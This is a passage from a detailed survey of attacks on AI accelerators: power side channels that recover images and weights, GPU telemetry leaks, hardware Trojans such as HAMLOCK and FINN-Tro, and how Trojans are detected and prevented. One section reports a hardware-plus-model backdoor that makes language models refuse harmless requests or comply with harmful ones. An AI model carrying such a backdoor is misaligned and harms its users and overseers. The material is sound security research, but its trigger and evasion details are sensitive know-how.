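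Ordinary training can't do this directly because it needs gradients of the trace, and nobody has a formula for the physical chip from which to calculate them. The researchers therefore measured traces on a real FPGA for many combinations of images and weights, and trained a second network, the surrogate model, to predict the trace from the image and the weights. Ordinary training can then use gradients calculated through the surrogate.

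They then kept the surrogate fixed and retrained the victim, adding a penalty to the usual classification loss for each training image. The penalty grew with the difference between the predicted trace and a constant one, such as the average of all traces. Training thus favoured weights that classified well and made the predicted trace flat.

To test the defence, the researchers repeated the Power2Picture attack and gave the recovered images to the original classifier. They measured the attack's success by the percentage of these images that the classifier labelled correctly, which would be 10 per cent by guessing.

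| Victim network | Recovered images classified correctly | Reduction from first row | Structural similarity to originals (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the circuit | 65.75% | – | 0.56 |
| Weights loaded from memory during the run | 38.70% | 41.1% | 0.34 |
| Loaded from memory, after retraining | 22.07% | 66.4% | 0.25 |

The published table gives the second reduction as 29.8 per cent, but its figures give 41.1 per cent ((65.75 − 38.70) / 65.75). The difference matters for judging the defence. Loading the weights from memory, which hides some of the leakage behind other activity, accounts for 27 of the 44 percentage points by which the attack got worse. Retraining accounts for the other 17, a 43 per cent reduction from the second row.

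Retraining reduced the network's own accuracy by less than 1 per cent and needs no extra circuitry or computing time, so it is attractive as an additional protection. However, the attack still did twice as well as guessing, and the test covered only simple digits and one kind of attack. A power trace that is flat in the surrogate model may still vary slightly on the real chip, and an attacker could detect smaller variations by averaging more runs.

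### Noise, shuffling and masking

Gnad and colleagues also suggest placing circuits that switch heavily near the victim, to hide the victim's signal in noise. They don't measure how well this works, but an attacker could probably offset some of the noise by averaging over more runs. If the random noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many runs, or 24,000 instead of 6,000. On F1, the part of each run that the attack uses lasts only 6.5 microseconds, so the additional runs may take little extra time if the image stays the same.

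The noise also has to be unpredictable. Moini and colleagues drew a lot of steady power by running 50,000 ring oscillators beside the victim, and the recovered images became clearer, apparently because a heavily loaded supply reacts more strongly to small changes.

Another suggestion is to process the pixels in a different order on every run, so that averaging mixes bright and dark pixels and the picture disappears. This should be much more effective than noise against the threshold attack, as long as the attacker can't learn the order. A single run would still reveal roughly how many pixels are bright. Shuffling would also require a different circuit, since the sliding buffer works only if neighbouring pixels arrive in sequence.

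Masking, a standard defence in cryptographic chips, splits each value into two random-looking parts. An input of 200 might become 143 and 57 on one run and other numbers on the next. With a weight of 3, the circuit computes 429 and 171, which add up to the correct 600, but neither part alone reveals the input. This roughly doubles the multiplications, and steps such as ReLU need special circuits because they can't be applied to each part separately. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about retrofitting protection to existing Edge TPUs, Google's small accelerators for devices.

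### What leaks from commercial GPUs

GPU customers can't add a sensor circuit to the chip, but NVIDIA's software reports the card's power and temperature to ordinary users. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) recorded these readings about seven times a second on an A40 data-centre GPU. It used two minutes of readings to identify which of four families a language model belonged to, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. Within two families, it also identified the number of layers or attention heads without error. However, the classifier only had to choose among eight public models it had been trained to recognise, so a company's unpublished design would be harder to identify.

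Seven readings a second are far too few to follow individual calculations, and Lee and colleagues point out that because GPUs work in parallel, an attacker often gets only aggregate measurements. Fu and colleagues got around this by making a user's private data affect how long a job took. They used a mixture-of-experts model on an A100 and combined the victim's conversation with 15 copies of a public one. All 16 conversations then continued with the same eight public tokens. The private history influenced which experts the victim's conversation used, and the job took more work for each expert that only the victim's conversation used. The attacker repeated this many times and watched for the drop in the card's power.

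The attacker used these delays to estimate the ages of 60 invented people, with an average error of 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and it required more than five minutes of measurement per person. The attacker also needed permission to add text to the victim's conversation, which few services would give a stranger. The result matters mainly because the attacker used an ordinary account and saw neither the private text nor the model's answers.

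Attackers who can get physically close recover more. Changing currents produce electromagnetic signals, and a probe can sample these much more often than the card's own sensors report power. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer designed to be built into devices. For each of the 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight, they calculated how many register bits would change as the chip processed known inputs, then checked which value's predictions best matched the measurements.

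Researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network running on tensor cores. This typically took about 100,000 recordings, and they had to choose the inputs so that only one unknown weight affected each result. Extracting billions of weights this way would be a very different task. They also detected data-dependent signals from an RTX 4090 through glass at a distance of one metre, but this is much easier than reading the data.

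A network's architecture is easier to recover from a distance than its inputs are. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna to record signals from five consumer GPUs from up to 6 metres away. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy, and settings such as layer sizes with 94.0 per cent accuracy.

None of these GPU attacks recovered a user's image or prompt from power readings. The clearest recoveries of text used other hardware or other side channels. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.2 per cent accuracy which of 50 sensitive words a model was writing, but the model ran on a Raspberry Pi's CPU. *SLAC* (2026) reports up to 94.8 per cent accuracy for words in prompts on Apple's M1 chip, using a cache that the CPU and GPU share.

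The simplest defence against remote attacks is to hide the power readings. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should switch them off when customers share a partitioned GPU or use NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed. However, Fu and colleagues found that a program without administrator rights, confined to one partition of their A100, could read the power of the whole card. Hiding the readings also makes oversight harder, because auditors could use them to tell whether a GPU is training a model or only running one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines this use.

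Switching off the power readings doesn't stop an attacker with a probe or an antenna. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks from the threats its confidential computing is meant to prevent. Owners of accelerators in public places therefore have to rely on shielding, locked enclosures and distance.

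## Hardware Trojans: malicious circuits inside an accelerator

An accelerator may already contain a hardware Trojan when it is delivered. Locks and shielding don't help against this, because they keep outsiders away from the finished chip. A Trojan usually has a trigger, which detects a chosen condition, and a payload, which does the harm when that condition occurs. Until then, the chip works normally and can pass its tests.

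### Who could alter a chip, and what they need to know

Few companies make a whole chip alone. A designer buys ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, adds its own circuits, and uses software to turn the result into logic gates and then into a layout. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, manufactures the chip from that layout. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, has separate attack models for the owner of a block, an outside design house and the foundry. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) adds anyone who intercepts the design files between companies.

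| Position | What the attacker can change | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a design block | The block, before the buyer receives it | The block's own design |
| Design tools | Every circuit the tool produces | Which part of that circuit computes the output |
| Design house | Any part of the chip | The full design, which it already has |
| Foundry | The layout, just before manufacture | What each area of the layout does |
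| FPGA configuration | The circuit, even after delivery | The file format, and the key if there is encryption |

A foundry that also tests the chips knows the test patterns, so it can choose a trigger that they never activate.

A Trojan aimed at a neural network also has to suit that network, which may not exist yet. Warnecke and colleagues point out that companies design accelerators such as Google's TPU independently of the models that later run on them. An attacker can get around this in three ways that researchers have tried: programming the Trojan after delivery, handling both the model and the chip, or choosing a payload that harms any model.

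One dishonest company is often enough to insert a malicious circuit, but attackers at different stages can also work together. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a metric for how severe such collusion would be.

### Triggers and payloads

A trigger has to be rare enough that ordinary testing doesn't set it off. It can respond to an input value, such as a certain pattern of pixels, or to an internal state, such as an unusually large number in the middle of the network. It can also count events, such as the arrival of images from a camera. At 30 images per second, a 32-bit counter takes four and a half years to reach its limit. The slowest kind is ageing, where the harm begins only when transistors have worn out. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) also lists random triggers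 and Trojans that are always on.

The payload can make the chip produce a wrong output, leak a secret or fail. A leak might come from a hidden voltage sensor or from a circuit that copies out a company's model weights. A failure can be a sudden stop or a gradual loss of accuracy.

### What neural networks add

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a wrong number deep in the calculation can change its decision without causing a crash. If a stop sign scores 7.1 and a speed limit sign 6.8, adding 0.5 to the second score makes the classifier choose the speed limit sign. In most other programs, a wrong number like this causes visible trouble.

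A Trojan's wrong answers also look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose a network is wrong 6 per cent of the time and a Trojan makes one more answer in a thousand wrong. The error rate rises to 6.1 per cent, and the owner would need more than 200,000 labelled images to distinguish that from chance by measuring accuracy alone. Comparing each answer with the one the same model gives on trusted hardware would reveal the difference much sooner, but few owners have a reason to do this.

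Neural networks also reduce the circuitry needed for a complicated trigger. A handful of logic gates cannot recognise a sticker on a road sign at any angle and in any light. But the network already reduces each image to numbers that describe its contents, so a Trojan only has to monitor a few of those numbers.

### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between model and chip

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with a chosen pattern. Earlier backdoors were entirely in the model's weights, where scanning software might find them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor into two halves, neither of which does anything harmful by itself.

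The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the image contains a small square. These values do not affect the rest of the network, which still classifies the image correctly. In the accelerator, one circuit monitors the sign bit or the exponent bits of those neurons' values. If the values all exceed their thresholds, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

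The attacker therefore needs access to both the model and the chip design, plus a few ordinary images for calibration. The three-neuron version succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with five images and 98 per cent with 500. A company that adapts customers' models to custom chips would have all three. In another version of the attack, someone uploads the altered model to a public website, and the victim sends it to a dishonest chip maker.

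The researchers tested the attack on four sets of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. With one altered neuron, the accelerator assigned every image containing the square to the chosen class. With three altered neurons, which are harder for a defender to find, the success rate was 93 to 100 per cent. Without the Trojan, it was never above 0.6 per cent. Two programs that scan models for backdoors flagged none of the altered models, because the attack causes no wrong answers on trusted hardware.

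Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. The altered model labels images with the square correctly, so further training has no error to correct. After several kinds of retraining and pruning, the single-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version at least 89.5 per cent of the time.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 0.4 percentage points for digits, 1.0 for traffic signs, 1.8 for small photographs and 2.8 for ImageNet. The ImageNet drop, from 71.6 to 68.8 per cent, is easy to measure with tens of thousands of test images, although the researchers call the losses negligible. A customer might still attribute it to the conversion of the model to low-precision numbers, which alone lowered a traffic-sign network's accuracy by about 3 points in experiments by Warnecke and colleagues.

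The malicious circuits are tiny, with an estimated area of 71 to 100 square micrometres in an old 45-nanometre process. The percentage of area they add depends on the size of the accelerator.

| Accelerator | Added area, three neurons | Added power, three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | less than 0.01% | 0.01% |
| LeNet | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10% | 3.39% |

In their published summary, Amgain and colleagues give the overhead as "as low as 0.01%" and call the Trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware detection tests. They argue that test inputs would almost never activate the Trojan and that normal differences between chips would hide its power use. The argument about power is plausible for the ResNet-18 accelerator but weaker for the VGG-16 design, which uses only 0.7 milliwatts in total, so even a tiny circuit increases its power use by more than 3 per cent.

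They also exclude GPUs, because they focus on small devices with custom chips. The attack would be difficult to move to a GPU, where a neuron may use a different circuit on each run. In a chip built for one network, each neuron always uses the same circuit, so the attacker knows which wires to watch. For accelerators that run several models, HAMLOCK relies on a compromised compiler to send the altered neurons to the infected circuits.

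### The same idea in language models

Raising one score can force a classification, but it can't make a language model write a sensible paragraph. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a hardware Trojan with a model whose weights store the malicious response. The Trojan recognises the trigger by comparing up to eight pairs of numbers inside the model. It then briefly inserts an unusual pattern of values, which makes the model give the malicious response. No ordinary input produces that pattern, so the model doesn't give this response on trusted hardware.

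The researchers tried to make models refuse harmless requests, express a negative opinion or comply with requests that they would normally reject.

| Model | Goal | Success without the Trojan | Success with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
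| Llama-2-7B | Comply with harmful requests | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Comply with harmful requests | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Comply with harmful requests | 13.2% | 69.2% |

The trigger can also be a word that the model itself writes, so a filter that checks only the user's prompt would miss it. This version made both smaller models refuse in more than 99 per cent of cases. But it also raised Qwen's refusals of ordinary requests from 10.4 to 17.4 per cent, which a user might notice.

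The researchers measured success rates on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, but they added the Trojan to an FPGA design only for a model with 260,000 weights. Their design software counted four additional lookup tables, which are small configurable logic elements, and six additional one-bit registers. Four lookup tables have 24 inputs in total, but comparing even two 32-bit numbers involves 64 bits. The software must therefore have saved logic elsewhere or simplified part of the Trojan, so the circuit's real size is unclear.

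This study does include some hardware checks. Its most concrete result is that 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs never activated the payload in simulation. This is weak evidence, because random inputs would activate hardly any Trojan with a rare trigger. The researchers did no physical tests.

### Attacks that ran on real boards

Warnecke and colleagues published the first of three attacks with a working FPGA demonstration. In 2023 they altered a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx that runs many different networks. Their Trojan is in the unit that loads weights from memory, and it replaces some of the weights as they arrive. It stores the replacements in a short list, which the attacker supplies after obtaining the victim's model. The model file never changes, so checking its digital signature does not detect the attack.

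The attack targeted a traffic-sign network and used a trigger pattern covering 6.25 per cent of the image. In software, replacing seven weights was enough for a 90 per cent success rate. On the board, with 8-bit weights, replacing 30 gave a 78 per cent success rate. The network misclassified stop signs with the pattern as right-of-way signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94 per cent. The trojan increased the accelerator's size by 0.24 per cent and did not slow it down.

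This attack requires two break-ins, one in the supply chain and one to reach the device or its updates. Warnecke and colleagues consider that realistic for states and multinational corporations. In their experiment, they loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A chip that can't be reconfigured would need a hidden way to receive the weights, which the researchers describe but didn't test.

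Raptis and colleagues attacked a spiking neural network, whose neurons exchange short pulses instead of ordinary numbers. They assume the accelerator's supplier also trains the customer's model. The supplier picks one neuron and calculates an input that makes it fire in a pattern never seen in normal use. A small circuit detects the pattern and makes the neuron fire continuously from then on.

They chose constant firing because it does more damage than silence. In a simulated network for recognising gestures, 22,877 of 25,099 neurons caused at least one new error when they always fired, compared with 2,501 when they never did. On an FPGA that recognised the four suits of playing cards, accuracy fell from 85 to 25 per cent because the network answered "hearts" every time. The Trojan increased the number of lookup tables by 0.14 per cent. This attack is a good way to disable a device at a chosen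 moment, but it is unlikely to deceive the owner for long because an answer that never changes is easy to notice.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an attack on FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. An attacker who can modify the compiler adds a counter and a payload to the circuit for the last layer. The attack needs no special input. The attacker also needs neither the user's model nor the training data, because the last layer of a classifier always produces one score per class.

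The counter activates the payload either on every fifth input or on all inputs from the fifth onwards. The payload adds a large number to the class 3 score, subtracts a large number from it, or swaps the scores of two classes.

| Payload | Digits, every fifth input | Digits, permanent | Photographs, every fifth input | Photographs, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
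| Add to one score | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from one score | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

These accuracies are close to what simple arithmetic gives. If every fifth answer is "3" and a tenth of the digits are threes, accuracy should be 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10, or 76.4 per cent. The attacker can therefore choose quite precisely how much damage to do. Subtracting from one score at every fifth input lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, which many users would never notice.

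FINN's check can't find the Trojan because it tests a single input and then resets the circuit, so the counter never reaches five. A customer who measured accuracy on the finished board would notice the more severe versions immediately. If the counter had to reach a much larger number, the harm would begin only after such a test. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that FINN's checks miss the Trojan. Their experiment supports that claim better than HAMLOCK's experiment supports the word "undetectable".

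### An ageing attack that adds no gates

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, March 2026) describes a Trojan with no trigger or payload circuit. A foundry or block supplier has to change some wiring before manufacture, so a program running on an unaltered accelerator can't carry out the attack.

Multipliers consist largely of small adders with three one-bit inputs. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the sum, but each input connects to different transistors. One type of transistor ages mainly while its input is 0. If one signal is 0 for 90 per cent of the time and another for only 30 per cent, swapping their wires makes some transistors age faster and others more slowly. The attacker chooses the swaps that most accelerate ageing in the multiplier's slowest paths.

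The chip calculates correctly when new, but the overstrained paths develop delay faults over the years. In simulations of an 8-bit multiplier, rewiring the slowest path added 29 per cent to its delay after four years, on top of natural ageing. In another common multiplier design, it added 48 per cent. When every adder was rewired, the first multiplier gave late results for 16 per cent of all possible input pairs after four years.

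The effect on accuracy varied a lot. After four years with 8-bit multipliers, the image network Darknet lost 55 percentage points, while the language model BERT lost 15 on a task with only two possible answers. The largest loss in any test was 64 points.

These results all come from simulations of a 22-nanometre process that include only one ageing mechanism. The timing of the damage also depends on the manufacturer's safety margin, which Heidary and Joardar set at four years of normal ageing. A wider margin or a lower clock frequency would postpone the errors, perhaps until after the chip is retired. If the attack worked as predicted, the chips would seem to have worn out early, and their owner would probably replace them without suspecting sabotage.

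### Comparing the attacks

| Attack | Attacker's position | Trigger | Payload | Overhead | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Designer, block supplier or foundry, with later access to the device | Pattern in the image | Replaces 30 weights | 0.24% of the circuit | FPGA board |
| Raptis and colleagues | Accelerator supplier that also trains the model | Specially calculated input | One neuron fires permanently | 0.14% more lookup tables | FPGA board |
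| HAMLOCK | Design house or foundry with access to the model | High values in up to three neurons | Raises one class's score | Up to 0.10% area and 3.39% power | Simulation |
| Heidary and Joardar | Foundry or block supplier | Ageing | Late signals in multipliers | No added gates | Simulation |
| FINN-Tro | Design tools | Inference counter | Changes output scores | Up to 6.7% more lookup tables | FPGA board |
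| HAMLOCK's language-model successor | Supplier that prepares both model and chip | Order of internal values | Unlocks a stored response | 4 lookup tables reported | Simulation and FPGA design software |

The smallest overhead figures are less precise than they look. Design software rearranges the whole circuit whenever anything changes, which can hide the extra hardware or power that a small addition uses. The infected spiking network needed eight fewer registers than the clean one, and all six infected versions of FINN-Tro's digit network used slightly less power than the original. Low overhead matters only when an inspector has a clean version for comparison, and a customer who buys a finished accelerator usually doesn't have one.

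None of these researchers manufactured a chip containing a Trojan. Tests on an FPGA board can confirm that the logic works, but not how hard it would be for a foundry to fit the extra gates into a crowded layout. There is even less evidence for the chips that train and run the largest models. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists Trojans in GPUs and TPUs as a way to corrupt models, insert backdoors or extract information, but none of the six attacks was tested on either kind of chip.

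## How hardware Trojans are searched for and prevented

Someone inspecting a chip for a Trojan doesn't know what triggers it, what it does or which transistors belong to it. Most search methods therefore need the circuit design or a trusted chip for comparison, and buyers of finished accelerators usually have neither.

### Why ordinary testing fails

Suppose a Trojan activates when a 32-bit input has one particular value. There are 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that at least one of n random tests hits the right one is

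P = 1 − (1 − 2^−32)^n

For a million tests, P is about 0.023 per cent. An even chance takes about three billion tests.

If a Trojan is triggered by one particular 32-bit value, a tester who knows which input to vary can try all 4.3 billion values in 72 minutes at a million tests per second. Each additional bit doubles the work, so if the trigger is two particular 32-bit values in a row, the same search takes about 585,000 years. The tester also has to compare every result with a correct one, because otherwise the Trojan could activate unnoticed.

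### Tests that look for rare signals

A trigger has to be rare, so an attacker will usually build it from signals that are seldom active. An engineer who has the circuit design can simulate the chip, list its rarest signals and choose test inputs that activate them. If a trigger needs four independent signals at once, and each is active in one random test out of 100, random tests set it off once in 100 million tries. Inputs chosen to activate each signal half the time set it off once in 16 tries.

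Buyers of finished chips can't simulate the design. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test processors for Trojans without simulating the chip being tested. They ran ordinary programs on a simulated open-source processor and listed the events that occurred least often, such as misaligned memory accesses. A language model then wrote short programs to cause these events, and it was given its compiler errors and failed attempts to correct. The team ran the programs on two other processors without using knowledge of their circuits.

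The programs activated 253 of the 304 rarest signals, or 83 per cent, on a processor with the same instruction set, and 86 of 101 on one with a different instruction set. These signals are possible triggers, and the researchers could count how many were activated because they simulated both processors. The owner of a real chip can't see its internal signals and would notice a Trojan only if its payload had a visible effect. The threshold for "rare" was also generous, as it included signals active up to 5 per cent of the time.

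The method would be harder to use on an AI accelerator. For example, a list of rare processor events wouldn't include HAMLOCK's trigger, which depends on values inside an altered model.

### Comparing power and delay

A Trojan draws a little power even while inactive, and every gate it attaches to a wire slightly slows the signal on that wire. Testers can measure a chip's power use and signal delays and compare them with those of trusted chips. To obtain trusted chips, they can measure a few samples and then take them apart to confirm that they contain nothing extra.

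Small differences between healthy chips limit what this comparison can find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), a paper on chips' built-in self-tests, puts the limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even if the limit is 10,000 times, a Trojan of almost eight million transistors could go undetected. Testers can find smaller Trojans by activating one part of the chip at a time.

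A Trojan is more likely to be detected in a small accelerator, such as the one whose power use HAMLOCK raised by more than 3 per cent. The ageing attack only swaps wires, so comparing new chips would reveal little trace of it.

Designers could build a Trojan detector into the chip, but according to the same paper, a dishonest foundry could also alter the detector so that it never raises an alarm.

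### Comparing the finished chip with its design

The most direct way to find a foundry's changes is to photograph the circuit. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this for four chips from different manufacturing generations. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then took thousands of images with an electron microscope. They used software to compare the images with the design file, which lists the position of every standard cell (a small ready-made circuit such as a logic gate).

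In the work described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team member altered the design files instead. The others then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing where they were. Each chip differed from its altered file in ten places. In four of them, the chip contained a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it contained a different logic cell from the one in the file.

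| Generation | Cells compared | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.41 million cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. A person can check 517 images by eye, but a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms at the 28-nanometre chip's rate.

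The study also imaged only very small areas. The 28-nanometre one measured 0.96 square millimetres, while an H100 measures 814. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph an H100. The H100's much finer features would also need smaller pixels, and halving a pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels. A laboratory could share the work among several microscopes, but inspecting a whole GPU this way would still be a major project.

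Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only samples. These samples still provide evidence about the other chips, because a foundry makes all copies of a chip from the same set of masks, the stencils for its circuit patterns. An attacker who wanted to infect only some chips would normally need different masks for them.

### Cells that look identical

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem of the three missed changes. They overlaid 50 copies of each cell type, where available, to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. If two cells have 16 distinct via positions between them and share 12, their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75.

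Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. It also reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres. But it increased them from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where bright specks in the images looked like vias. The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement for three of the four chips, but by its own figures, false alarms fell for only two.

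The study's most important result is that such comparisons cannot tell some cells apart. In the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells had identical via patterns but different functions. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, such as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. The first study had chosen its replacements at random, so it probably overestimated how well imaging works against an attacker who knows which cells look alike.

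To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a small processor in which two such swaps gave every program full privileges. They didn't manufacture the processor. The Trojan has no trigger, so a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it.

The remedy is for designers to tell their software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding them from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area by only 0.013 per cent, signal delay by 0.047 per cent and power by 0.022 per cent. Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalike cells in newer generations, although their evidence for this trend comes mainly from one 28-nanometre chip. Leading AI accelerators are several generations newer than that chip.

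A foundry could also alter the chemical treatment of a transistor without changing any visible shape. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but imaging a whole chip this way would be slow and expensive. According to *Two Countermeasures*, good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

### Checking the design itself

If a block supplier or a design tool inserted the Trojan, the chip will match its infected design, so engineers have to search the design files. Only companies with access to those files can do this.

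Information-flow tracking marks secret data, such as a model's weights, and follows the mark through every gate. An AND gate passes the mark on only if the secret could change the gate's output. When the other input is 0, the output is always 0, so the mark stops there. If a mark reaches an output that should never carry weights, the engineer has found a leak. The method is less useful against a Trojan that only changes a classification, because the scores are supposed to depend on the weights.

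In formal verification, software tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input, so testers don't have to guess the trigger. For an image classifier, one property could be that the same image always gets the same scores, however many images came before it. FINN-Tro's counter would violate this property at the fifth input, but HAMLOCK would satisfy it because its behaviour depends only on the current image. Detecting HAMLOCK would require a different property, such as that every score leaving the chip equals the sum computed by the last layer.

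A formal proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. The number of possible internal states also grows so quickly with circuit size that engineers often have to check one block at a time, which can miss a Trojan spread over several blocks.

### What AI tools have found so far

Writing properties and tests takes experts a lot of time, so researchers are trying to automate it with language models. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) surveys this work and applies an automated workflow to NVIDIA's open NVDLA accelerator, examining the block that receives configuration commands and forwards them to the other blocks.

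The workflow listed what needed protection, compared the block with a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses, and wrote a test plan and test code. The block's 50-bit commands don't include who sent them or whether the sender has permission. In simulation, the block forwarded 30 of 31 test commands, and the workflow flagged all 30 as violations. The other command went to a dummy destination because its address belonged to no unit.

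All 30 violations reflect the same design weakness, which is that the block doesn't check anyone's permission. This weakness isn't a Trojan, and the study didn't test whether the tools could find one. It may not matter in a finished product, because another part of the chip could filter the commands first. An engineer who knows the whole chip would have to judge whether it does.

Other steps also need people. According to the survey, language models invent facts, and a generated property is useful only if it runs and constrains the design. A property that is true of every circuit always passes, so checking it reveals nothing about the design. The researchers therefore want simulation and formal proofs to verify the models' output.

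### Hiding the design from the factory

Split manufacturing divides chip production between two factories. An advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted one adds the upper layers. An attacker at the first factory can see the gates but not all the connections, and so has trouble working out where a Trojan would be useful.

The gates' positions reveal many of the missing connections, because design software places connected gates close together to keep wires short. In *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this and similar patterns in the software's layouts to reconstruct 96 per cent of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. Designers can move connected gates apart to prevent this, but that lengthens the wires and slows the chip. Sending half-finished wafers between factories also adds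 cost and can lower the yield.

Logic locking hides a design's function from the factory. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key and loads the key only after manufacture. For example, an XOR gate inserted into a wire passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. Without the key, the factory doesn't know exactly what the circuit computes.

An attacker with the locked design and one working chip can often recover the key. A solver program finds an input for which different keys give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, discards every key that gives the wrong output, and repeats. If each trial eliminates half the remaining keys, 128 trials are enough for a 128-bit key. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik used this attack in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms* (2015) to unlock 418 of 441 test circuits.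 With later locking schemes, each trial eliminates far fewer keys, but other attacks have broken several of these schemes.

Designers can also leave little empty space in a chip's layout, which makes extra gates harder to fit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams strengthened layouts while three specialists tried to insert Trojans. Filling empty space doesn't prevent the cell swaps that Dorschel and colleagues describe, because those need no additional space or wiring.

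### Trusted factories and independent chips

A customer could instead use a factory it trusts. The US Department of Defense has run a trusted foundry programme since 2004, in which accredited suppliers control who can handle the designs and masks. This reduces the number of people who could tamper with a chip, but it doesn't show that a particular chip is free of Trojans. Using a trusted factory also limits the choice of technology. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the leading AI accelerators.

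A customer who can't trust any single supplier can run the same work on chips from different suppliers and compare the results. Identical chips don't help, because they contain the same Trojan and respond to the same trigger. Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues (2024) make this point in *ResiLogic* about circuits that take a majority vote among three copies. In their simulations, these circuits failed about 70 per cent of the time on average when one cause affected several copies.

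Sheikh and colleagues propose building the same function from different gates. For example, one circuit can compute "A and B, or C and D" with two AND gates and an OR gate, and another can do it with three NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. If all four inputs are 0, the correct output is 0. When an attacker forces the output of the gate that takes A and B to 1, the first circuit wrongly outputs 1. In the second circuit, that gate already outputs 1, so the answer stays correct. For circuits such as adders, they report up to five times better resilience with varied designs.

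An AI company could apply the same idea to whole accelerators by running some of a GPU's requests on a TPU as well and comparing the results. The two chips round their calculations differently, so the company would have to compare the final classes or allow small differences in the scores. Checking one request in 100 would take little extra computation, but it would miss 99 per cent of the answers that a Trojan changed, and an attacker might need to change only one. The comparison also can't detect a Trojan that leaks weights without changing the results.

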